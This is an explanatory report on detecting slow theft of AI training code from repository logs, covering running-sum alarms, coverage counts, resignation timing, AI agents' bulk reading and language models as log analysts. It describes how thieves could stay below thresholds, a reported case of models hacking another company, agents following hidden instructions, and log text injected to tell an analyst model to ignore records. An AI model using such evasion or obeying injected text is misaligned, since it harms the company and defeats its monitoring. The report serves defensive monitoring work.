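| 1 | Ben, who works on payments | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 2 | Mira, who designs training experiments | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | Tomas, who investigates failed training runs | 60 | 0 | 12 |

Ben opens one or two new repositories on most days, too few for any sensible daily threshold to flag. But his total of 72 is six times the normal total.

Mira is much harder to detect. If honest engineers' counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate, 0.6% of these engineers reach 22 in 60 days. An alarm at 22 would flag about 12 of 2,000 honest engineers. It would also miss Mira about half the time, because she reaches 22 only if her ordinary reading in that period is average or above.

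Real counts probably vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because engineers change projects or spend a month fixing other teams' bugs, and some are more curious than others. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean, which is 12 here. If the true variance is 48, a negative binomial distribution fits better, and 9.6% of honest engineers reach 22. That makes about 190 false alarms every 60 days.

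Even with this wider spread, Ben is still easy to detect, because he has to open at least 60 new repositories and an alarm set at 60 would flag an innocent engineer only about once every five years. But if he wanted only the most important dozen, he would add just those to his normal total and be nearly as hard to spot as Mira.

### A running sum

An alarm at 60 is reliable but slow. Ben's 60-day total would reach 60 around the 48th day of the theft, when he would already have most of the system. Lowering the alarm to 30 would catch him after about 18 days, but with the wider spread it would also flag about 40 innocent engineers.

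A running sum can react sooner. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey methods for noticing that a stream of measurements has changed. A threshold on each day's count ignores everything that happened before that day. The method known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the past forward in one number:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of new repositories that the engineer opens on day t, and S(t−1) is the sum from the day before. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary reading from building up. The company raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The "max" stops S from falling below zero, because otherwise a quiet year could leave S so low that a later theft wouldn't push it past h.

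The allowance should lie between the honest rate and the rate the company wants to detect. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / log(λ₁/λ₀)

The honest rate λ₀ is 0.2 a day and Ben's rate λ₁ is 1.2, so k is about 0.56. If the company accepts one false alarm a month across all 2,000 engineers, the limit from Xie and colleagues works out to about 5.9 repositories.

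In this example, Ben works honestly for three days and starts stealing on day 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New repositories, x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Running sum, S | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.64 | 4.08 | 4.52 | 5.96 |

The alarm comes on day 12, when Ben has nine of the 60 training repositories.

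Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ log(1/α) / D

The false alarm rate α is 1 in 42,000 here, because 2,000 engineers work 21 days a month. D measures how much evidence an average day of theft provides, and for Poisson counts it is λ₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). Ben's D is 1.15, so the delay is about nine days, as in the example.

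If Mira spreads her ten repositories evenly over 60 days, her rate is only 0.37 a day and her D is 0.056. The delay is then about 190 working days, but she finishes in 60. Even accepting a false alarm every working day would only shorten the delay to about 137 days. Since the formula gives the best achievable delay, no other way of adding up the same counts would catch her in time.

Ben could also slow down to one training repository every three working days. His total rate would then fall just below k, and the sum would not tend to rise. For slower thefts, the company could run a second sum alongside the first, with k set at 0.27. It would then detect him after about 68 working days, when he would have taken 23 repositories.

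An honest engineer who joins a project and opens eight new repositories on the first morning would also push the running sum past its limit of 5.9. Since ordinary thresholds are already used to detect bursts, the company could count at most two repositories per day in the running sum. Eight repositories in one morning would then add 1.44, while Ben's steady theft would still add up as before.

### Estimating the normal rate

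These calculations assume that the company knows the honest rate. In practice it has to estimate each engineer's rate from past records, and small counts make poor estimates. Heidema and colleagues simulated the running sum with an average of 0.1 events per observation, which is close to the rate here. Even after 1,000 observations, or four years of working days, the average time between false alarms still varied from one simulated baseline to another, with a standard deviation of 44% of the mean.

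If an engineer opens no new repositories during the baseline period, the usual formulas set both k and the limit to zero, so the next new repository they open raises an alarm. At an average of 0.2 new repositories a day, about 1.8% of honest engineers would open none in 20 working days, which is 37 people at the imaginary company.

Heidema and colleagues propose a limit that allows for the uncertainty in the baseline. They tried it on records of chikungunya, a viral disease, among returning travellers. With some expert knowledge built in, it detected nine major outbreaks and raised one false alarm. This is encouraging for small counts in general, but someone stealing code may deliberately stay below the limit, a problem that doesn't arise with outbreaks.

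A peer-group baseline would give the company more data. Over 60 working days, twenty teammates provide 1,200 days of records, compared with 60 for one engineer.

Disease researchers have a version of the running sum for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tests a version based on the negative binomial distribution because it might reduce false alarms. With the wider spread, 60 days of Mira's reading provide only about a fifth as much evidence as before. The adjusted test can limit false alarms, but it would take several times longer to catch her.

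### Long windows and short logs

A longer window (the period over which the company adds up reads) makes a steady theft easier to detect, because the number of stolen reads grows faster than the random variation in an honest engineer's reads. Once the window is longer than the theft, the extra days add only noise. The table shows this for Mira, who takes ten repositories over 60 working days. The last column divides her extra reads by the standard deviation of an honest engineer's count, assuming Poisson counts.

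| Window, in working days | Honest total | Mira's extra reads | Extra reads ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 120 | 24 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 50 | 10 | 1.4 |

The company doesn't know how long a theft will last, so it would need to check time windows of several lengths, and each one adds false alarms. Longer windows also don't average out lasting differences between people. An engineer who always reads twice as much as everyone else will still look unusual after a year, unless the company compares that engineer with their own past activity.

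*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) found a similar pattern in synthetic records of 2,000 ordinary users and 99 malicious ones. The detector was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more attacks with fewer false alarms. For long attacks, the score rose from 0.70 with 12-hour windows to 0.91 with 96-hour windows. For short attacks, it peaked at 0.77 with 24-hour windows and dropped to 0.55 with 32-hour windows.

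Those scores are probably too high, because Beadles and Cain tuned part of the scoring on the same data they used for the test. Their longest window was only four days, far short of 60. To detect longer campaigns, they scored each six-day stretch by its most suspicious days, and the top two days worked better than the top three. This method suits an attacker who has a few glaring days, but Ben has none.

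The window can't be longer than the period for which the company keeps logs. With only GitHub's seven days of clone records, the company would see five of Ben's thefts and probably one of Mira's. The running sum partly avoids this, since it needs only yesterday's S and today's count. But the company also has to know which repositories are new to each engineer. If its records go back 90 days, a repository that someone last read four months ago looks new, which raises honest engineers' totals. A permanent list of the repositories each engineer has ever read would solve this and take up little space, although it is still personal data. An analyst would also need the old records to check an alarm.

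### How far the research goes

Gates and colleagues come closest to testing slow accumulation on real source code, but even their patient simulated thief took nearly everything within about a month. A theft of 500 files, about the smallest they simulated, would add only 100 files a month if spread over five months. The average user already read about 300 new files a month, and their results don't show how many such thefts a detector would catch.

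Commercial products do add up events over longer periods. *Reframing Threat Detection* (2019), which describes a product called esINSIDER, claims that "virtually nobody" connects events over weeks to find a continuing campaign. Microsoft has since added a cumulative count to Purview, its compliance software. The count totals what a user has sent out through all channels over the past 30 days and compares it with norms for the organization or the user's peers, according to *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*, cloudscout.one's copy of a product notice. Microsoft says this can find removals that rules about single events would miss. The count covers material leaving the company, so it wouldn't detect Ben while he was still collecting.

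### Counting the right repositories

Mira's 10 thefts are hard to detect because she also opens 12 other new repositories. A company can improve its chances of detecting them by counting only the reads that matter.

One such measure is coverage, the share of a particular system's repositories that a person has read. Ben's coverage of the training system rises from 0% to 100%. If an honest payments engineer's new reads were spread evenly over all 4,000 repositories, only 0.18 of the 12 would be in the training system. Mira's coverage rises from 83% to 100%. Suppose an honest engineer in her position opens one of the remaining ten repositories about twice a year, or 0.5 times in 60 working days. Mira opens all ten, which is far outside the normal range.

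The company can also count reads that lead to no work. An engineer who opens a repository for a legitimate reason often edits it or reviews a colleague's change soon afterwards, while a thief needs only the copy. Suppose honest engineers edit or review code in 60% of the new repositories they open. They would leave 4.8 of the 12 unused, and Mira would leave 14.8.

| What the company counts over 60 days | Honest engineer | Mira | Alarm at | Innocent people flagged |
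|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new repositories | 12 | 22 | 22 | 12 of 2,000 |
| New repositories with no later edit or review | 4.8 | 14.8 | 15 | 0.3 of 2,000 |
| Training repositories new to that person | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.3 of the 150 who work with the training code |

Both narrower counts are proposals, and their rates are invented. The table also assumes Poisson counts, so there would be more false alarms in practice. The ranking of the counts should still hold, because each narrower count excludes much of the ordinary reading but still includes all of the theft.

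Coverage gives an earlier alarm. When Mira has four of the training repositories, she still lacks six, and she can't lower that count by reading less elsewhere. But the company needs a list of the repositories in each system. It could make one from the build instructions, which name the code that each program depends on. The alarm should respond to a rise in coverage and not wait for 100%, since a thief may skip the parts that free software can replace. An engineer who transfers to a new role will produce the same rise, so an analyst would check for a transfer first.

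The count of unused reads is slower, because the company has to wait perhaps a month before it can say that no work followed. Some jobs also consist mostly of reading. Gates and colleagues point out that people who build the software need to read widely without editing, and that debugging often takes engineers into other teams' components. Security reviewers would have many unused reads too. The count is easier to evade as well, since a thief can correct a spelling mistake in each stolen repository, though each correction shows the thief's name to the code's owners.

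### A second clone of the same repository

A fresh full clone of a repository that someone already has suggests the code is going to another machine. Unlike the other signals, this one could apply to Tomas, who has read all 60 training repositories.

This signal would work best against an outsider who steals Tomas's token. The outsider doesn't have Tomas's copies and has to make new ones, so 60 clones of repositories that Tomas already holds would be a good reason to call Tomas. Tomas himself could copy the folders he already has, so the signal would catch him only if he carelessly cloned the repositories again.

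Each year, new laptops would also cause false alarms here for about 38 of the 150 engineers who work with the training code. The company can rule out most of these by matching the clones with its records of who received a laptop. This signal is also a proposal, with no measured recall here.

### Resignation dates

The timing of thefts has been easier to study because court records often give the dates. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (2011) examined 86 cases and reported that many insiders who stole their employer's intellectual property took some of it in the 30 days before they left.

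In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) calculated the time between the last known theft and the departure in 26 American cases with exact dates, then fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, about 70% of last thefts fall in the final 60 days of employment and just over 30% in the final three weeks. Looking back more than about 130 days adds little.

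The 70% figure needs some caution. The curve fitted the 26 cases poorly, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They included only thieves who left before anyone discovered the theft, so the figure doesn't cover people who steal and stay. It also counts only each thief's last theft, which can come months after the main ones, as Ding's last upload did.

Moore and colleagues write that a two-month review could catch about 70% of these thieves. That assumes the reviewer recognises every theft in the logs. They left distinguishing theft from legitimate activity to later research, so the study gives no false positive rate.

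Even so, a resignation helps a company decide whose reading to examine. Suppose the imaginary company applies the alarm at 22 new repositories only to the 300 engineers who leave each year, and looks at each person's last 60 working days. With the wider spread of counts, the alarm would flag about 29 innocent leavers a year. It would flag about 800 if the company applied it to all 2,000 engineers throughout the year. Checking the 29 leavers would take 58 hours, at two hours each. The rule would still miss Mira about half the time, so it would be worth adding the coverage count for people who work with the training code.

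Companies can already automate part of this. Under Microsoft Purview's policy for data theft by departing users, a resignation date from the personnel system or the deletion of the user's account can trigger monitoring. But the thief chooses the resignation date, so Mira can finish collecting, wait six months and then resign. Moore and colleagues advise companies to keep logs for at least as long as the period they plan to review, and a company worried about someone that patient would have to keep them much longer.

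### When the whole system is part of the job

None of the counts of first-time reads helps detect Tomas. He opens 12 new repositories in 60 days, like everyone else. He had read the whole training system before he decided to steal it, and he edits and reviews that code every week. If he resigned, the company would have a reason to examine his reading, but the analyst would find only reads that his job explains.

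If Tomas reads exactly as he would have without the theft, any detector based on his reading would flag him as often as an honest engineer in the same job. Its recall for thieves like him therefore equals its false positive rate. A detector that flags 1% of honest engineers in that job would catch 1% of these thieves, and to catch half of them, the company would have to flag half of the honest engineers too.

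The company therefore has to watch what leaves its network, or keep the code on machines it controls. It can also reduce the number of people in Tomas's position. If it divides the training system into the four compartments described earlier, only 15 of the 150 engineers need all 60 repositories. To get all 60, an engineer who works on the 20 cluster-software repositories would have to collect 40 more, which would bring their 60-day total to about 52. Even with the wider spread of counts, an alarm at 52 would flag an innocent engineer less than twice a year.

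## AI agents as readers of code and as analysts of the logs

The counts that might expose slow accumulation rely on an honest engineer opening only about one unfamiliar repository a week. That may stop being true as engineers hand work to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step, choosing each file to read or command to run. If an engineer asks an agent to find every use of an old function, the agent may read hundreds of repositories in an afternoon.

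Some people think baselines of normal access will soon be of little use for detecting theft, because agents make bulk reading common and obscure who is behind it. Others reply that agents are easier to monitor than people, because a company can give each agent its own identity, restrict its permissions and record its full session.

### How much agents read

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. A decision can be any kind of action, so the total doesn't show how many files the agents read, but no human workforce of ordinary size acts that often.

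Evidence from other companies is thinner. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects where coding agents are active has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. No code host appears to have published how many of its clones come from agents.

Even modest use of agents would distort the counts at the imaginary company. Suppose each engineer's agents open one repository a day that the engineer has never read. Over 60 working days, that adds 60 repositories to the engineer's usual 12, for a total of 72. Ben, the payments engineer who stole the whole training system one repository at a time, also reached 72. An alarm set at 60, which almost never flagged innocent engineers before, would now flag more than nine in ten of them.

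The company can raise the alarm threshold to account for the agents' reading. If Ben's agents read as much as everyone else's, his total becomes 132, which still stands out. Mira needs only ten extra repositories, so her total is 82. If honest counts still follow a Poisson distribution, a threshold of 82 would flag about 13% of honest engineers, or 260 people, up from 12 at the old threshold for detecting her theft. Real honest counts would overlap more with the thieves' counts, since some engineers run agents all day and others never do.

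Legitimate use of agents can also trip threshold-based rules. An agent that starts on an empty remote machine has to clone the code first, so an engineer who sets ten agents to work on ten private repositories within six minutes could trigger Elastic's token rule.

### Whose name goes in the log

All of this assumes that the log attributes the agent's reads to the engineer. Whether it does depends on how the agent signs in.

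| How the agent signs in | What the code host can record | What the company still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| With the engineer's own token | The engineer's account and the token | Whether a person or an agent made the request |
| With an application's credential | The application or the type of credential | Often, which engineer asked for the work |
| Under its own identity | The agent, its session and the person who started it | Why the agent needed the code |

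An agent on a developer's laptop commonly uses the Git credentials already stored there. When it clones a repository with them, the record looks the same as if the developer had typed the command. The simplest remedy is to issue the developer a second token that only their agents use, because GitHub's clone records show which token was used.

With an application's credential, as with any shared service account, many people's reads appear under one name. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* shows that some events include the application's ID number, but that number doesn't identify who read the code if all 2,000 engineers use the same application.

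GitHub gives its own agent, Copilot, a separate identity. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an enterprise owner can filter the audit log for Copilot's actions over the past 180 days. Each event has a field that marks the actor as an agent and another that names the person who started the work. Events from an agent session also include the session's identifier. GitHub's example of such an action is creating a pull request, a proposal to change code. A company that wants to track what the agent reads should have it clone a test repository and check whether the clone record has the same fields.

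These labels don't apply to a thief's own agent. The researchers who reached an OpenAI repository with Claude's help used an employee's account, and a company would have no reason to label such an intruder's requests as an agent's in its logs.

### What session records add

A clone record doesn't show why someone wanted the code. When an agent does the cloning, the reason is often written down, because somebody had to type the task. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that customers could collect prompts, responses and tool calls (an agent's requests to open a file or run a command). The records cover Copilot's cloud agents, its command-line tool, and Copilot in editors such as VS Code.

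These records can capture activity that the code host's other logs miss. When Ana opens a file from an old copy on her laptop, GitHub has no record of it. If she asks Copilot to open the file, the tool call can appear in the session record. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out that GitHub's ordinary audit log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot locally, so the new stream fills a gap. The stream doesn't record Ana copying the folder to a USB stick herself.

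Each streamed session record includes the user's number, the time and the text of the request or response, but has no separate field for the repository, the token or the session identifier used in the audit log. To match a session to a clone, an investigator would have to find the repository's name in the text, or match the records by user and time. GitHub trims any text that would take a record over one megabyte and marks the record as truncated, so a tool call that returned a very large file might be incomplete in the log.

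According to GitHub, an administrator can use its website to filter recent agent sessions by repository, by the user who started them and by agent, including agents from other companies. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that a session's log shows Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository.

GitHub's stream of session records was still in public preview in 2026. It was available only to enterprises that manage their users' accounts centrally or keep their data in a chosen region, and an owner had to switch it on. Customers who request the records through the API instead can go back only 48 hours, so they need to collect them at least every other day. GitHub can send session records and clone records to the same destination, unless that destination is Microsoft Purview, which accepts only session records. A Purview customer would have to keep the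 clone records somewhere else and compare the two.

The session records can also contain the code that the imaginary company is trying to protect. If an agent reads a training recipe and explains it, both the recipe and the explanation may end up in the log store. The company should restrict access to that store about as tightly as access to the training repositories, because a thief could otherwise copy the recipes from the logs without cloning a repository.

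### Are agents easier to watch than people?

If agents have their own identities, the company can exclude their reads from each engineer's total. Mira's count goes back to 22, against a normal 12, and the detector works as well as it did before. The company then needs another way to judge what the agents read.

Facade, Google's baseline detector, describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. Kantchelian and colleagues state that this doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents. They think their training method could be adapted, but say that how to describe such identities is an open question. If an agent used Ana's token, Facade's description of Ana wouldn't include what she had asked the agent to do.

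The agent's task might better describe what it should be reading. A company could compare each session with earlier sessions that had similar tasks in the same repository. If an agent asked to fix a rounding error in the payments code starts reading training recipes, the mismatch is clear from the first file. A human analyst who could see the prompt would do something similar, but nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a code host.

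Narrow permissions are more dependable, and they hinder agents less than they hinder people. Suppose each agent session gets a credential for three repositories. An engineer who wanted all 60 training repositories would need at least 20 sessions and a plausible task for each. The agent also shouldn't be able to read anything that the engineer can't, or the engineer could use it to get around those restrictions.

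Anthropic's figures show how closely a company can watch agents. Mint reports that every agent action on the platform passes through a monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. A company could hardly make its engineers wait for a program to approve every command they type.

But the figures come from Anthropic, and a block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor allowed or how many harmless ones it stopped. The monitor is also used to detect more than code theft.

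Agents are also a new kind of suspect. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent might copy code that its user never asked for, or follow an instruction that an outsider hid in a file it read. The person named in the log is then innocent, and the prompt may be the best evidence of their innocence.

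On balance, the optimists have the better argument about agents that a company runs itself, under separate identities and with narrow credentials, but the pessimists are right about agents that borrow an engineer's token, which is easier to set up. Neither arrangement helps much with Tomas, whose job covers the whole training system. He has a legitimate reason to ask an agent how all 60 repositories fit together, and he could photograph the answer, which might be two pages long.

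### Language models as analysts

Records of this kind are too long for people to read, so companies have begun to use language models to read them. At Anthropic, a second monitoring system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to a person. Human reviewers therefore depend on the automated review to select the right transcripts.

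At the imaginary company, a detector with a daily false positive rate of 1% takes up five hours of analysts' time a day. If a model correctly dismissed nine in ten of the false alerts, checking the rest would take half an hour. If it also dismissed one in ten of the real thefts the detector flagged, a recall of 80% would fall to 72%. Whether the time saved justifies the missed thefts depends on what share of false alerts the model fails to dismiss and what share of real thefts it wrongly dismisses, and there is little public evidence about either.

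*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten language models on the records of a simulated company. A conventional program determined every event, and a language model wrote only the text of messages and similar documents, so the records that belonged to a threat were known exactly. The simulation covered 51 days and produced 2,904 records, of which 106 were true signals.

Three simulated employees caused those signals:

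- Jordan carelessly put a password or key in a proposed code change.
- Tasha, who was disgruntled, looked through other departments' work tickets and logged in at odd hours.
- Jax was a thief. His planned behaviours included cloning an unusual number of repositories, emailing data to a personal address, and collecting files over several days before moving them to a cloud folder. He also tricked a colleague, Chris, by telephone and got into Chris's account.

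Each model worked in three stages. It first read records from before the trouble began, so anyone it flagged there was a false positive. It then read the main records in seven-day windows and selected people who showed at least two warning signs. Finally, it read the full history of each person selected and classified them as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. A separate scanner looked for exposed passwords, so the main scores cover only Tasha and Jax.

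All ten models caught both of them. Eight also judged Chris suspicious or worse, although he was Jax's victim. Two of the three people those models accused were guilty, which gives a precision (the share of accusations that are correct) of 2/3, with a recall of 1. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

| Model | Innocent people flagged in the early records, of 48 | Final judgement of Chris | F1 |
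|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 123B, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Innocent | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large 675B, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Coder | About 1 | Suspicious or a threat | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | Suspicious or a threat | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | Suspicious or a threat | 0.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 have the same final score, but in the early records Llama flagged 81% of innocent staff and DeepSeek flagged 2%. The gap is a factor of 39, not the two orders of magnitude Flynt describes. It is still large enough that DeepSeek is usable and Llama is not. A company that chose a model by final score alone could end up investigating most of its staff.

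The mistake of suspecting Chris matters for cases involving stolen tokens and for those involving misbehaving agents. On the day of the intrusion, his account had a session from an unfamiliar device and home network while activity from his own phone and work computer continued as usual. Devstral and Opus treated the conflicting sessions as a sign that somebody else was using the account. Claude Sonnet also reported the normal logins but still labeled Chris suspicious.

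Flynt credits no model with correctly citing repository cloning, and the only citation, by Llama 3.3, was a false positive. The models caught Jax through other behaviour, such as his late hours and the files he collected. The test gives no evidence that a language model can recognise bulk cloning, though the simulation triggers behaviours at random and may have produced few cloning records to find.

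### What three simulated insiders can't show

Catching two wrongdoers out of two is weak evidence of high recall, because a detector that catches only half of all thieves would still catch both a quarter of the time. The false positive rates are also imprecise. With 48 innocent employees, the smallest rate above zero is about 2%, which would mean flagging 42 people at the imaginary company. Google looks for rates thousands of times lower when it scores single events, and a test of this size can't measure rates that low.

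The simulated logs were also easier to read than real ones. Some records had fields that marked an unfamiliar device or an address outside the company's network, and the record of Jax moving his collected files included the day he started collecting them. GitHub's clone records have no such fields. Ben's theft might not have got past the middle stage, since he shows only one kind of warning sign and the pipeline requires two within a week.

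Flynt acknowledges that all the results come from one simulated company and one pipeline design. The wording of the instructions also affected the output. When he rewrote them as ordinary prose, the four models he retested kept their final scores but invented their own names for the behaviours, with Haiku inventing 23. Software that sorts alerts by exact label would have missed those findings. Stronger models have appeared since March 2026 and may do better, but a larger test would be needed to show it.

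None of the simulated insiders tried to deceive the analyst. A thief controls some of the text in a log, including the client program's description of itself, and could use it to instruct the model to ignore the record. A company can remove such fields before the model reads the log, but it would then lose clues like the name "gheist".

The imaginary company could run a better test on its own records. Its analysts have already checked last year's 5,000 alerts, so it can measure how many of the false alarms a model would dismiss. Measuring recall is harder because the company has had at most a few real thefts. It would have to stage some, as Google did with its fifteen volunteers, and include thefts by people who copy code from their own projects.
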